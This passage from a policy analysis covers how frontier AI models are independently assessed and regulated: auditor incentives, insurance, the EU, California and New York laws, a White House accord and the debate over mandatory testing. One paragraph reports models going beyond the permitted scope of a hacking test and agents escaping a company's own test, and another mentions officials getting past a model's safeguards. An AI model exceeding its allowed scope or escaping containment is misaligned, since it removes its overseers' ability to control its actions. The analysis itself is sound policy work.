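The comparison with accounting offers limited reassurance, because public companies choose and pay their auditors, just as AI developers would choose and pay their verifiers under the leading proposals. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw. Verifiers would compete for clients, and a developer with a doubtful model would have good reason to prefer the most lenient one. Some proposals also give certified developers protection in court, which would make a lenient certificate even more valuable. A government could revoke the licences of careless verifiers, but only after discovering that they were careless.

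Pooled funding and neutral assignment work best together. Each developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the assessor and pay a fixed fee. In the earlier example, a harsh report would no longer cost the assessor $4.5 million, because the developer would have no say in the next contract. The best evidence for this approach is the Gujarat trial. Auditors there reported far more truthfully after similar reforms, though the trial also included repeat measurements. Developers could still lobby over who runs the pool, so the independent body would need protection too.

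Government assessors don't depend on fees from the companies they assess, and they may be the only assessors who can work with classified information about weapons. But a government can also be a customer of the companies it regulates, and if it sees AI as a race with a foreign rival, it may not welcome a report that delays its leading company.

Insurance relies on self-interest instead of trying to remove it. If developers had to insure against harm to others, an insurer that underestimated a model's risk would have to pay the resulting claims. It could charge a careless developer more or require an audit before offering cover. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner ignores the risk that a fire will spread next door, but an insurer that covers the whole street has a financial reason to prevent the fire from spreading.

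Mandatory insurance would do less to prevent rare, enormous harms than frequent, moderate ones. In the earlier example of published weights, a 1% yearly chance of very costly attacks meant an expected harm of $300 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would expect to pay only $10 million of that, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that each year on preventing the attacks.

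Insurers also know little about the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, and another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, and that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

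Supporters can reply that a legal requirement would give insurers the power to demand that information. An auditor hired by an insurer, or by a hospital that plans to buy the model, would also work for a client who wants to hear bad news. That seems to be the most useful part of the idea, and would help even if the policies covered only a small share of a disaster's losses.

### Scarce experts, secrets and delay

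All of these designs need assessors who know both how to get the best out of a model and how, for example, a virus laboratory works, a combination the Frontier Model Forum calls rare. Barnes says METR's recruiting is limited partly by its fundraising, because AI companies offer rapidly rising pay. Pooled funding would help with salaries, but if a law suddenly required dozens of audits, people who only know how to complete a checklist could end up doing them.

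Many of the people who understand the work come from the companies. Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI because he wanted it to be more open about its research, is now on METR's technical staff. Someone with that background knows where to look but might also bring old loyalties or grudges. Making former employees wait before they assess their old company reduces this problem but worsens the shortage of qualified assessors.

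Developers also worry about leaks of confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. The strictest limits details of an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. Working at the developer's site can be safer still, because the most sensitive files never leave the building.

Models can exceed their limits in outside tests, as they can in a company's own. On August 3, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI of 19 events in which models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's model. Assessors who handle such models need strong containment. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from one of its own tests a month earlier, so this is a reason to hold companies and outside assessors to the same standard rather than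 to exclude the assessors.

An audit that begins when a model is finished can delay its release, which is a fair objection. The objection is weaker against embedded assessors, who can follow a model through training and know the company's systems before an emergency. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a company liaison to save time. Some delay is intended, though, since an assessment that could never postpone a launch would be of little use.

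Even an assessor with secure funding, full access and the right to publish can only report that a model is dangerous. The company that stands to profit can still release it unless a board committee, a court or a government intervenes.

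## What do laws and public commitments require?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires developers to get outside approval before releasing a model. The EU's rules come closest to requiring outside assessment. California and New York mostly make companies publish their own safety rules and results. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

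| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to start in January 2027 | Signed September 2026 |
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Six companies |
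| Outside assessment | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose it | Much the same as California | Promised |
| Independence | Evaluators must be independent, but the company appoints them | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
| Publication | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as California | No promise to publish |
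| Staff who report problems | EU whistleblower law | Special protection for risk staff | General state labour law | Nothing specific |
| Enforcement | European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

### Why the EU's open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models to that category. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

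The Act leaves most of the testing to the developer. Companies can sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that sign also promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company itself judges whether its model is about as safe as the earlier one. It also finds and appoints the evaluators, and no neutral body assigns them.

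The Code addresses conflicts of interest inside a company by calling for the staff who assess risk to have incentives and enough independence to judge it without bias. Meta declined to sign the Code, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

The Act exempts models from some technical documentation only if they have an open licence. The Next Web explains that a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users. Meta's old Llama licence, which had a limit of 700 million users, would therefore not have qualified. Even a model with an open licence loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk.

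According to the Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, an open release already gives outsiders much of the information that the documents would contain, but it doesn't make a powerful model safe. The recitals add that early notice is especially valuable because safety measures may be harder to apply after an open release. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it.

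But notifying the Commission about a model doesn't mean the Commission has approved it. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which works if the developer runs it on its own servers. If the weights are already public, the order can't remove the copies that others have downloaded.

### California and New York make companies publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and report how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

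The law requires the same report for open-weight models as for models offered through an API, because it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it.

The company writes its own framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Still, SB 53 lets the state enforce the framework for as long as it stands, whereas such promises used to be voluntary. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is a useful check on a company that assesses its own model, though a biased judgement made in good faith would not break the rule.

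The $1 million penalty is small for the largest developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $2 billion for a company earning at that rate.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in New York's financial regulator. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

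Federal policy may limit the influence of state AI laws. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from the cost of "varying State laws". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge one in court, and Congress can override it.

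### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 partly fills a gap in ordinary whistleblower law by protecting employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it, every month, what the company has done about their report.

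The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across a bad test result may not be covered. To count as catastrophic, a risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to authorities and managers but not to journalists, so it would have done little to protect Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's priorities.

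In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and, in some circumstances, people who go public. To be protected, they must report a breach, whereas in California reporting a danger can be enough. Companies that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. New York relies on its general labour law, which already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to the public.

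### What the White House accord leaves to the companies

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

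This is close to the internal audit function that Gomez and colleagues proposed, but it adds an outside check. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories.

In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees are also due to meet by January 31, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" for this. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the deadline for hiring one by signing a contract.

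The accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that it also doesn't define who is qualified to assess a model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The companies choose their auditors and will presumably pay them. A firm that helped design a company's controls could be hired to judge them. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the two-page accord.

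Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when listing agencies that could deal with bad actors. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, though, which might include one that falsely claimed to have kept its promises.

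The signatories differed over what the pact had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Both views are consistent with its text, which mentions that laws may eventually follow.

### When the government disagreed with Anthropic

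In June 2026, Trump signed an order letting the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees, Newsday reports. The same month, the Commerce Department showed that it could also act without a developer's agreement.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later it received an export control directive to keep foreign nationals from using either model. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had apparently found ways past the safeguards. Anthropic said the directive contained no specific details of the security concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

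Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched off both models for everyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day.

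The two sides disagreed about residual risk. Anthropic had judged its safeguards good enough for a launch, but officials acted as if they weren't. The directive gave no details, so outsiders can't compare the evidence. The reversal doesn't show who was right either, because Anthropic may have improved the safeguards or the officials may have decided that they had overreacted.

Export controls are also an odd tool for this purpose, because they keep technology from foreigners, but a weak safeguard is just as useful to an American criminal. The order could work only because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers.

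The government also had its own interests. Basu described Amodei in September as a "MAGA bogeyman", so a sceptic could suspect that politics as well as safety motivated the order. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, says the order also helped prompt a British government study of how losing access to the best American models would affect the economy.

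### Bills in Congress, and a company's own draft

Congress has not agreed on a general AI safety law. In September, Duball described Congress as deadlocked, with Trump still opposed to legislation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, also introduced in 2025 and led by Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect staff who report a serious danger from AI, even if nobody has broken the law.

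On October 16, 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would instead bar a developer from deploying a model if it skips the tests.

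Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, The Next Web reported.

Companies often supply draft laws, and few legislators know as much about testing models as Anthropic does. But a company that writes the rules that will bind it has a conflict of interest. Critics usually accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules so strict that only it can easily comply. Sacks has made this accusation repeatedly. Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries hard to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget.

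The October draft raises a different worry, because allowing unlicensed evaluators and setting a high bar for blocking a release would ease the burden on every leading developer, including Anthropic. This looks more like ordinary self-interest than regulatory capture, though Anthropic may have thought a stricter bill could not pass. Circulating the draft confidentially made the conflict of interest worse, because critics could not examine it until someone leaked it.

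Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft has interests on both sides. Such a rule would mainly affect the few companies with the strongest models, but Microsoft owns a large share of one of them, OpenAI.

### The case against mandatory testing

Sacks compares a testing agency to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In posts quoted by Kahn, he predicts that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Queues would form if the agency were too small. If it could test two models a month and developers submitted three, twelve models would be waiting after a year, and the last of them would wait another six months. A law could let developers release a model if the agency missed a deadline, but an overloaded agency would then let models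 through untested.

The next objection is the cost to small firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If that fixed cost were a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while one earning at Anthropic's recent rate would spend about 0.015%. Exemptions protect companies below the threshold but not those just above it. Kahn replies that restaurants also have to follow rules that big chains can afford more easily, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation ends competition, but so few companies can afford to train a leading AI model that losing even one would matter more than losing a restaurant.

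Sacks also argues that testing would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content. But those rules don't delay a launch the way testing would. By Raschka's count, the best open model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind. A month of testing would use up about a third of that lead in public releases, but less of the lead in research, because the company could keep training its next model while the government tested the last one.

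These objections are strongest against a broad rule and a badly staffed agency. A rule limited to a handful of models a year would create shorter queues and spare most small firms, but someone would have to decide in advance which models were dangerous enough to include. Training computation is an easy measure to use, but it will miss more of them as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

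Mandatory testing would also need a tester that politicians can't pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, a supposedly independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Staff in that position might find it hard to fail a model that the president wanted on the market, or to pass one from a company he disliked.
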